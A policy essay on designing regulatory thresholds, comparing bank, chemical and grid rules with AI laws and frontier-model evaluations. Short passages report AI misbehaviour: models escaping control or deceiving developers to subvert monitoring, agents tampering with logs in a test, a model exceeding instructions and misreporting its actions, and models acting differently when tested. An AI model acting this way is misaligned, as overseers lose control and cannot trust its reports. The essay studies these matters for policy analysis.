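| Use | Software that screens job applicants | The company that sells or uses it | Once everyone agrees what the software is for |

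### Harm written into law

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
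- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois also set the threshold at more than 50 people. In all three states, compute and revenue determine a developer's tier. The harm figures determine which dangers a developer must assess and which incidents it must report, so it gains little by planning around the number 50.

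The words "single incident" matter more. Suppose criminals use a model to run a fraud that takes $10,000 from each of 200,000 people. The total is $2 billion, but if each theft counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. The grid's low tier has the same weakness.

Developers also have to apply the definition before any harm has occurred. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. One expert might put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, and no available data would settle the disagreement.

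The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard even a past event can be to classify. It killed nobody, and damage of $1 billion seems very unlikely. California also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during an evaluation, but it tested hacking skill, not deception, so a lawyer could argue for or against a duty to report.

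The EU's upper tier is defined relative to other models. The AI Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", but gives no date for the comparison. Read literally, an unchanged model could stop meeting this definition once newer models overtook it, though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before. The Act largely avoids this problem for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which it presumes to have high-impact capabilities, but not for efficient models trained with less.

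In 2026, EU lawmakers set another harm threshold without using a number. Their amendments to the AI Act ban systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child abuse, if the provider intends that use, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Two officials could disagree about whether the quoted phrase covers a system that produces one such image in 10,000 attempts, as they could about Diver's unreasonable-risk rule for pilots.

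### How a company decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had such a policy. The 2025 version set the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them.

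Much depends on how "significantly" is defined. Raman and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in risk against a base case, such as what the same person could do with a search engine and a library. They also warn that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. A model may explain a procedure to someone who has no laboratory, and a weaker model without safeguards may do more damage than a stronger one that refuses harmful requests.

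A typical assessment has six steps:

1. The company describes the danger, for example a science graduate with no weapons training who wants to make a pathogen.
2. Staff turn it into tests. These may be exam questions, simulated tasks, or trials in which some people use the model and others do not.
3. Testers try to get the model's best performance, with good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes a version trained not to refuse, because a determined attacker would do the same.
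4. Specialists judge whether the scores would mean much in a real laboratory or network.
5. The company compares the evidence with its threshold and leaves a margin for error.
6. Senior managers decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards.

Errors can occur at every step, and errors in the third nearly always make a model look weaker than it is. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

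### A noisy score near the line

Suppose a company gives its model 100 separate tasks that a weapon maker would have to complete. It has decided that any model able to do 60% of all such tasks needs stronger safeguards. The 100 tasks are only a sample, so the score will differ by chance from the model's true success rate p. With n tasks, the typical size of this error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points. A false alarm occurs when the test places a model above the line although its true rate is below it. A miss is the reverse. The company can act on any score of 60 or more, or it can leave a margin and act from 52.

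| True success rate | Needs the safeguards? | Chance of error if the company acts at 60 | Chance of error if it acts at 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | No | 0.1% false alarm | 8% false alarm |
| 50% | No | 2% false alarm | 34% false alarm |
| 56% | No | 21% false alarm | 79% false alarm |
| 64% | Yes | 21% miss | 1% miss |
| 70% | Yes | 2% miss | Under 0.1% miss |

The margin nearly eliminates misses, but a model at 56% will usually get safeguards that it does not need. Whether this is a good bargain depends on the cost of each mistake. If q is the chance that the model is really above the line, the company should act when

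q × (cost of a miss) > (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act once q exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If all true rates were equally likely beforehand, q reaches 5% at a measured score of about 52, so a company that weighed the two errors this way would choose the eight-point margin. As with the six chemical sites, the ratio does not come from the data.

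Random error shrinks as the company adds tasks. With 400 tasks it halves, and the chance of missing the 64% model when acting at 60 drops from 21% to about 5%. But if the testers' prompts are poor and get eight points less out of the model than a skilled attacker would, the 64% model scores 56 on average, and a company that acts at 60 misses it 79% of the time. Adding tasks then makes the problem worse, because scores cluster more closely around 56, and with 400 tasks the miss rate rises to about 95%. Acting at 52 on the original test brings the miss rate back to 21%, so the extra eight points of margin only make up for the poor prompts.

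Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which result the company reports. If a company ran the 100-task test three times with fresh tasks and reported the lowest score, the 64% model would score below 60 about half the time. A threshold rule therefore has to set in advance how many tests count and how to combine them.

A test can no longer rule out a capability once a model completes nearly all of it. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary, Anthropic's own best task-based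 tests of research ability now have the same problem. Decisions about thresholds depend more on judgement as models become more capable.

### Two companies that chose the cautious side

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It had not used these safeguards for any earlier model, and it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold that requires them. As a safety margin, its policy also requires them when the company has not yet shown that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

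The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that check prompts and answers and block help with weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large file unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions and add moderately to computing costs. It kept the option of removing or adjusting the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

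Acting on weak evidence made sense because a false alarm would have been a fairly small and reversible burden, while a miss could have done great harm. Banks near the $10 billion threshold do the opposite. But Anthropic was also prepared. When it launched its previous model, it expected to need the safeguards soon, so it had already done much of the work. A developer that had not built them would have had more to do.

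OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

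This line was about how the model behaved, not how capable it was, and no US law set the standard. The wording suggests a narrow failure, which makes the case good evidence that a company will sometimes stop at its own line. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop over dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back a model that ignores instructions and misreports its work, whereas being very good at biology makes a model easier to sell. Outsiders also cannot tell how far below the bar the model was, or whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

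### A result of 1.97 against a line at 2

Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public version of its August 2026 risk report put the speedup at less than a factor of 2, which seems to be the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

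A measurement of 1.97 can't show whether the true figure is just below 2 or just above it. If the typical error were 0.2, which would be small for such an estimate, and we knew nothing else, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. Both versions of the report may be honest, but "less than 2" leaves out how close the measurement was to the line. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

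In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. Anthropic's 2025 rule for weapons counts a model as over the line until the company shows that it is well below. If Anthropic had applied that rule here, 1.97 would have been enough to trigger whatever follows from crossing the threshold.

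Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Revising a threshold can be sensible, since early definitions are often vague. But unlike a bank approaching the $10 billion line, an AI developer can redefine its own threshold as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

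### Who checks the company's answer

In the United States, the developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides the result. None of the three state laws requires a state office to repeat the tests, and the outside audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which is a stronger check, but until it does, it also depends on the developer's evidence.

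METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments are the most detailed outside reviews so far. METR has tended to accept the company's conclusions but question the arguments for them. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users' or developers' work was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak.

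By August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability will stop justifying a low rating as models become more capable, so the next model needs a new argument.

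The terms of these reviews limit what the public can learn from them. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR had far more access for the November reviews, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms. Readers therefore have METR's well-informed opinion on the near-tie at 2 but little of the data behind it.

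Classifying a model correctly also does not guarantee that its safeguards work. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. To its credit, Anthropic found and published this itself. But the model was in the right tier throughout, so checking the tier alone would not have revealed the problem.

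### Lists of high-risk uses

Some laws, including the EU's rules for high-risk systems, list the uses that count as dangerous instead of measuring danger. They don't rely on test scores, so they avoid the kind of noise in the example, but there is still uncertainty about what the software does.

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, because it does only one of these things:

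- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement
- preparing for an assessment that someone else makes.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for exemption from the high-risk tier. Software that sorts CVs by date of arrival clearly qualifies, but software that ranks applicants does not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that highlights "relevant experience" for a recruiter is harder to place. Its seller could call this preparatory work, but a recruiter with 400 CVs will probably open the highlighted ones first.

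The 2026 amendments kept the self-assessment. The Commission had proposed that providers using the exemption should no longer have to register their systems in the EU's public database, but lawmakers kept a simplified registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which reproduces the text that the European Parliament adopted in June. A provider must still document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it.

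The amendments also narrowed the high-risk class for AI inside regulated products. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A camera sold to stop a machine when a hand comes near has a safety function, but the same camera sold to save electricity does not, even if workers come to rely on it for safety. Classification therefore depends partly on how the provider describes the product, which is much easier to change than the megawatt or asset figures used in the older systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments as a whole "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly give the EU more time.

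A national authority can reclassify a system that it thinks the provider has wrongly exempted. The Act provides for fines if the provider misclassified the system to escape the rules, but treats honest mistakes differently. The authority has to find such systems first, however. The US chemical programme checked the figures only for facilities it had already rated high-risk, and an EU authority could make the same mistake by inspecting only the systems that providers had declared.

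### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, a narrower law of this kind that the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score 51% of the weight and the interview 49% is covered, while one that gives each 50% is not, even though the two would make almost identical hiring decisions. Few employers write such weights down, so in practice each one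 decides for itself whether the law applies.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, did not use such a tool, or used one and had concluded that the law did not cover it. The researchers called this "null compliance", because a missing audit does not prove a violation.

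Neither the students nor the city could tell how many of the 391 should have published, so the study can't measure avoidance. It does show that when firms assess for themselves whether they cross a line, the regulator can be left without even a list of the firms near it. The EU's register should work better, since a provider that claims the exemption must register in a public database. But a provider that never considers its system a listed use still won't appear there. The duties for listed uses don't begin until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use the exemption.

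## Which design changes make the edge work better, and what do they cost?

Regulators can keep a fixed line and still change what happens near it. Averaging measurements over time and counting a corporate group as one firm have the best record. Smaller steps between tiers reduce what firms lose by holding back, but more firms then hold back. The power to designate individual firms below the line has a mixed record in US finance, where it led to a long court case and then fell out of use. AI regulators still need something like it for small models with strong abilities.

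### Smaller steps

Firms stay below a threshold because all its duties apply at once, so a regulator can spread the duties over several thresholds. The formula used for when banks stay below a threshold, k(ln(z/T))² < F, gives a rough idea of the effect.

Suppose k = 1 and crossing a single line costs 4% of a firm's yearly profit, so F = 0.04. The regulator replaces it with four lines that cost 1% each, far enough apart that no firm holds back from two at once. Firms are spread evenly in log size, with 100 in every 2.7-fold range (one unit of natural logarithm). A firm whose natural size is a distance x = ln(z/T) above a line loses a share x² of its profit by shrinking to it. If d is the largest distance at which holding back still pays, the losses of all the firms that hold back add up to 100d³/3 for each line.

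| | One step of 0.04 | Four steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Widest distance, x | √0.04 = 0.2 | √0.01 = 0.1 |
| Largest cut in a firm's size | 18% | 10% |
| Firms that hold back | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 4 × 100 × 0.1 = 40 |
| Average loss for each of them | 1.3% of profit | 0.3% of profit |
| Total loss, in yearly profits of one firm | 100 × 0.2³/3 = 0.27 | 4 × 100 × 0.1³/3 = 0.13 |

Replacing one step with four equal ones doubles the number of firms that hold back, halves the average amount each holds back, and halves the total loss. More generally, n equal steps multiply the number of firms that hold back by √n and divide the total loss by √n, while the combined reduction in log size stays the same.

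Senior bankers say the Federal Reserve's plan for surcharge steps of 0.1 percentage points would subject them to "death by one thousand cuts" (*Banks fear G-Sib tweak will increase capital volatility*). Banks would indeed cross lines and revise their capital plans more often, but each revision would be much smaller. A bank whose score drifts by 10 points a year now changes bucket about one year in ten, and its surcharge then moves by 0.5 percentage points. With buckets 20 points wide, it would change bucket every other year, and its surcharge would move by 0.1 percentage points. The average yearly change is the same, but its standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.05 percentage points.

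The 2019 bank categories fit the calculation, since clustering appeared at $100 billion, where new duties begin, and changed little at $250 billion.

An AI law could require documentation at one compute threshold, evaluations at a higher one and outside audits at a third. The EU instead starts all four upper-tier duties at 10^25 FLOP and ends the open-source exemption there too. More thresholds would mean more boundaries to police, and a developer whose training compute grows 4.6-fold a year would cross a tenfold gap between thresholds in about 18 months. Some duties, such as having a security plan, also can't be split into parts.

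### Averages

Using averages makes window-dressing harder, because a bank can cheaply cut its derivatives for a day but not for a whole year. The best evidence that this works is that banks required to report daily averages pulled back less from repo markets at quarter-end.

Averaging can also steady a result that fluctuates for other reasons. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to average banks' stress-test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

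Averaging over 12 months delays the point at which a growing developer crosses the threshold. If its spending or user numbers grew 4.6-fold a year, the average would be only about half the current level. NERC avoids this delay at power plants by using the highest capacity of the past year, though one unusually high month then counts for a whole year.

Capability tests need averaging, but training compute doesn't, because it only accumulates. If a company has to run a test three times and report the mean, a typical random error of 5 percentage points falls to about 3, and the company can no longer pick its lowest score. Averaging does not correct for weak prompts, which lower every score.

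### Adding related units together

Counting a whole group's assets stops US banks from splitting up to stay below a threshold, as long as the law covers every kind of group. The Dodd-Frank Act's stricter rules applied to bank holding companies. In 2017, the Congressional Research Service found one bank with more than $50 billion in assets that the rules didn't cover because it had no holding company. Six holding companies for savings institutions, mostly insurance or investment firms, were also above $50 billion but not covered.

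The chemical programme had no such protection. Each facility filed its own survey, so officials might not notice if a company moved part of its stock to another yard.

California, New York and Illinois add affiliates' revenue together, and all the AI laws add a developer's later training to the original run. A regulator could go further and add up the compute of separate models that a developer runs as one system. This would answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about hundreds of small models working together. But compute doesn't add up the way bank assets do. Ten models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, for jobs such as translation and captioning, would total 2 × 10^25 FLOP but lack the abilities of a single model trained with that much. The rule would need a test of whether the models work together, which officials would have to apply case by case.

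### Designating firms below the line

Residual designation deals with dangerous firms or models that fall outside a line. Of the four AI laws, only the EU's allows it. The US has tried it on large nonbank financial firms.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can put a nonbank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. At least two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the chair, who is the Treasury Secretary. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. None is still designated, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

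The council told the insurer MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review, after two stages of undisclosed analysis. Over the following year, staff met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. The council voted nine to one to designate MetLife in December 2014, 17 months after the notice. MetLife sued, and a federal judge struck down the designation on 30 March 2016.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) found that the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. She did not decide that MetLife was safe.

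In its guidance, the council had promised to assess how vulnerable a firm was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and considered only what would follow. It argued that MetLife's reading of the law would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. That position is reasonable for a consequence-based tier, which measures harm but not its probability. However, it departed from the council's guidance. Collyer noted that an agency may change its interpretation if it explains why.

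The guidance also defined a threat as an impairment severe enough to significantly damage the wider economy. The council added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife but never estimated what they would lose, and it declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral. It also maintained that the law did not require it to consider cost. The cost would have been hard to estimate because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that MetLife would have to meet.

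The government promised to appeal (Insurance Journal, *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal*, 2016) but dropped the appeal after a change of administration.

GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, left the tier by changing its business. When the council designated it in July 2013, it was the largest participant in the US market for commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt, with $43 billion outstanding. The council feared that its distress could start a run on the money-market funds that held this debt. GE Capital then sold roughly $272 billion of assets, more than half its total, and cut its short-term funding by 86%, according to Mondaq's *FSOC Rescinds Systemically Important Designation of GE Capital* (2016). It also stopped lending to US consumers and gave up its US banks. It asked for release on 31 March 2016, and the council agreed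 on 28 June, giving its reasons in *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016).

The Federal Reserve had postponed some of the new requirements until January 2018, which the Bipartisan Policy Center described as a kind of "suspended designation". GE Capital left before those requirements applied, and the prospect of them may have been enough to make it leave. GE may also have had commercial reasons to sell, and some of the danger may have moved to the buyers. Even so, this is the best example of a firm that left a tier by becoming less dangerous. The council had judged the whole company, so GE Capital could not leave the tier by reducing a single measure.

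CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024. The council selected no company for designation in that period, and its designations committee never met, although the committee's charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that the committee had no company to consider. Other committees monitored financial risks, and the auditors found no failure of duty. They suggested changing the charter.

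The council may have had nothing to designate, but the test for designation has also changed with the party in power. Guidance adopted in 2019 told the council to deal with risky activities first and designate a firm only if the benefits justified the costs. The council removed both conditions in 2023. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposes to restore them and to raise the threshold from "substantially" impairing the financial system's support for the economy to causing "severe damage" to the economy. The council was still working on the final text in July, according to U.S. Treasury (2026).

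Rules for an activity apply equally to every firm that does it, whereas designation puts extra costs on one insurer while its rivals can sell the same products without them. Three advocacy groups object in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that the proposal will make risky firms harder to designate. That seems likely, since the council would have to show more before acting.

One proposed step is worth copying. Before a full review, the council would tell a firm and its regulators how they could remove the threat, and would expect them to address it within 180 days. A firm could then do what GE Capital did without first spending three years in the tier.

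Delay would do more harm in AI than in insurance. The largest training runs have been growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, so they would become almost nine times as large in the 17 months it took to designate MetLife. If compute efficiency improves by a factor of 1.9 a year, the compute needed to match the model under review would fall by about 60% over the same period. A provider that had already published the model's weights could not take them back. Even a simple numerical case can be slow, and the Commission took 11 months to designate WhatsApp under its rules for online platforms.

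The MetLife ruling does not bind the Commission, but it shows a mistake to avoid. If the Commission publishes a method for weighing the AI Act's designation criteria, it should choose one it can follow in every case and explain any departure in writing. A vaguer method would be easier to follow but would leave developers unable to predict the result.

Adding a second line can achieve some of the same results automatically, without a vote. Under the US bank categories of 2019, a bank with at least $100 billion in assets joins the $250 billion banks if it also has $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure. If it has $75 billion in cross-border activity, it joins the $700 billion banks. Heim and Koessler suggest similar pairings for AI, such as training compute with capability tests or with the number of users. A law could, for example, cover any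 model above 3 × 10^24 FLOP that reaches a set score on a test of hacking skill. Each extra line has its own edge, but a developer would have to stay below all of them.

### Presumptions that a firm can rebut

A rebuttable presumption deals with firms that the line wrongly includes. A firm that crosses the line goes into the tier unless it can show that it does not belong there. Under such a rule, NV Energy might have argued that its isolated 500-kilovolt lines were not critical to the grid.

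The EU already has this rule for models above 10^25 FLOP. The nearest thing to evidence comes from the chemical programme, which could set a low threshold because it released most facilities after only a single survey. But officials released facilities after running their own model and did not have to answer arguments from each company's lawyers.

If the Commission had to assess rebuttals for a third of the 165 models forecast to be above the line by the end of 2028, it would have 55 cases. The unit that evaluates models started enforcement with 36 people, who also have other work. A provider can choose tests that favor its model. Requiring it to submit every relevant test it has run, including failed ones, would reduce that problem.

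Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as a developer can later drop those that prove unnecessary. That order suits AI because the safeguards would be in place while the developer argues that they aren't needed. The state laws give developers no way to make that argument, so the retail group in the earlier example has to keep the heavier duties even though its model, trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, is unremarkable.

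### Indexation and lines relative to the leaders

Automatic adjustment keeps a threshold meaningful when legislators or officials are too busy to update it. In 2015 the Federal Reserve acknowledged that economic growth would push up the largest banks' scores, and promised to review the coefficients periodically. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that the review did not take place until 2026. In the meantime, the size score of a bank with a constant share of global activity would have risen by 29%. They write for the banks' lobby, the Financial Services Forum, but the delay is a matter of record. According to EconoTimes, Bowman said that some of the Federal Reserve's dollar thresholds have not changed in four decades.

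Indexing a dollar amount is easy. US regulators will raise one exemption threshold for consumer credit by 4%, from $73,400 to $76,300, on 1 January 2027. Two banking associations asked in June for the thresholds in the 2019 bank categories to be indexed too, and for an immediate increase to make up for growth since then, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026).

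If a threshold is indexed, the choice of base year may matter more than the choice of index. The average surcharge of the largest US banks is now 2.7%. The Forum estimates it would be 2.3% under the Federal Reserve's proposal and 1.7% if the Board adjusted for all economic growth since 2012. Indexation shifts lobbying from the threshold to the base year. It can also go wrong if the danger grows with the economy, because a firm with the same share of a riskier system is itself riskier.

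There is no neutral index for updating an AI compute threshold. If training methods become 1.9 times as efficient each year, adjusting for them would lower a line of 10^25 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^24 after three years. Keeping pace with the largest training runs would instead raise it almost a hundredfold over the same period. Heim and Koessler regard "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, as a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure.

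Kumar and Manning found that a line set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a steady number of new models. But at the recent rate of growth, a leading model would fall below that line after about 18 months, though it would be just as capable. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. A relative line therefore works for choosing which new models to study first, but a regulator that wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger needs a line that moves down.

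The Commission can amend the EU's threshold but has no deadline for doing so. The Federal Reserve's missing review suggests that such a power needs a deadline, perhaps with a default change that takes effect if officials do nothing.

### Separate rules for leaving a tier

If a firm can leave a tier as soon as it drops below the line, it has a reason to dip below it briefly. An online platform must stay below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year before it leaves the EU's strictest tier. Under Dodd-Frank's harsher "Hotel California" provision, a large bank holding company that took government rescue money in the financial crisis can't escape the stricter regime by giving up its banking business.

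FSOC must review each designation at least once a year. It needs the same supermajority to release a firm as to designate one, so a minority of members can keep a firm in the tier even after most members have changed their minds.

Sticky exits make firms more reluctant to cross a line. If a firm expects to be above the line for only one year but must carry the duties for three, its cost of crossing triples, and the range of sizes over which it holds back widens by a factor of about √3. In the example with F = 0.04, firms whose preferred size is up to 1.41 times the line would stay below it, compared with 1.22 times without sticky exits. The change would matter little to firms that expect to keep growing, as most banks near $10 billion did.

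A 2017 bill in Congress would also have let banks leave the stricter regime by holding capital worth 10% of their assets or exposures. A firm can use this kind of exit by becoming safer, without having to shrink.

An AI model's training compute never falls, so a model above the line stays there however old it gets. In the EU, a provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment of a designated model after six months. In the states, a developer leaves the heavier tier in the January after its yearly revenue drops to $500 million or less, even if its models are as dangerous as before. A better exit rule would depend on whether the model can still do serious harm. Age alone is poor evidence of that, because attackers can use old models too.

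### Minimum duties below the line

Basic duties that apply to everyone address the risk that builds up just below a threshold. The clearest example is FERC's new controls for low-impact grid sites, which are estimated to cost each small owner about $34,000. They take effect too late for there to be evidence yet of how well they work.

Banking regulators are doing something similar after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had been allowed to leave unrealised losses on some securities out of its capital. According to Orrick (2026), a March 2026 proposal would make banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count most of these losses, with five years to adjust. The proposal would extend an existing duty to lower categories of banks without changing the lines between categories.

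Minimum duties do little to reduce clustering. If a quarter of the duties in the F = 0.04 example applied to every firm, the cost of crossing would fall to 0.03, and about 17 firms would hold back instead of 20. The duties are mainly valuable for protection and information, since a regulator can't designate a firm it doesn't know about.

Reporting still costs money, and regulators are under pressure to cut it. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising a reporting threshold in the Basel framework to €350 billion could spare 24 banks from reporting and shrink the additional reporting pool by 60%. Those banks would save money, but supervisors would have less information about the banks that may approach the G-SIB threshold next.

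The EU requires documentation for models well below 10^25 FLOP, but the three states require nothing of a developer whose largest model is below 10^26. The states could require a short notice for any model above 10^25, with a compute estimate and a contact for incidents. This would cost these developers little and give the states a list of the firms near their line. New York City had no such list for its hiring law.

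### Checks on reported figures

After thousands of chemical facilities reported incorrect danger distances, the Department of Homeland Security began to collect simple facts, such as quantities, and do the calculation itself. AI regulators could likewise ask for the number of chips, the hours of use and the utilisation rate, and calculate the compute themselves. This would remove arithmetic errors and differences in method, though a developer could still report false inputs.

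Frequent reports help too. The surcharge on large US banks depends mostly on their December risk indicators, but the banks send these indicators to the Federal Reserve every quarter, so officials can see a dip at year-end.

To find models that belong above the line, examiners have to check some of those reported below it, but not all. In the earlier example of a company with €1 billion in turnover, hiding a model is no longer profitable once the chance of being caught reaches one in three. Examining a random third of the models reported just below 10^25 FLOP would be enough if the examiners always found the truth and the Commission imposed the maximum fine. Real inspections would miss some cases, so the sample would have to be larger or be combined with other evidence, such as cloud providers' records and whistleblowers' reports. The checks would take staff time and risk leaking trade secrets,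 and a check on compute would not catch a small model with strong abilities.

### The four AI laws against these features

EU law includes most of the features, and the state laws include few of them. "Untested" in the table means that a feature is in the law but has little or no public record of use. That applies to every feature of the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

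| Feature | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | Partly present: lines at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but all upper-tier duties start together | Partly present: a compute line, then a revenue line | Partly present, untested: as in California | Partly present, untested: as in California, with a later start for audits |
| Averages or totals over time | Present: compute accumulates | Present: compute accumulates, revenue covers a full year | Present, untested | Present, untested |
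| Related units added together | Partly present, untested: gap for outside companies that modify a model | Partly present, untested: affiliates' revenue, but not the compute of separate models | Partly present, untested: as in California | Partly present, untested: as in California |
| Designation below the line | Present, untested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rebuttable presumption | Present, untested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
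| Indexation | Absent: the Commission can amend the line | Absent: yearly review, recommendations only | Absent: recommendations from 2028 | Absent: recommendations from 2029 |
| Separate rules for leaving | Partly present, untested: reassessment of designated models | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Minimum duties below the upper line | Present: documentation, with exemptions for open-source models | Partly present: basic duties below $500 million in revenue, none below 10^26 FLOP | Partly present, untested: as in California | Partly present, untested: as in California |
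| Checks on reported figures | Present, largely untested: first formal requests in August 2026 | Absent: no routine checks | Absent: no routine checks | Partly present, untested: audits of large developers from 2028 |
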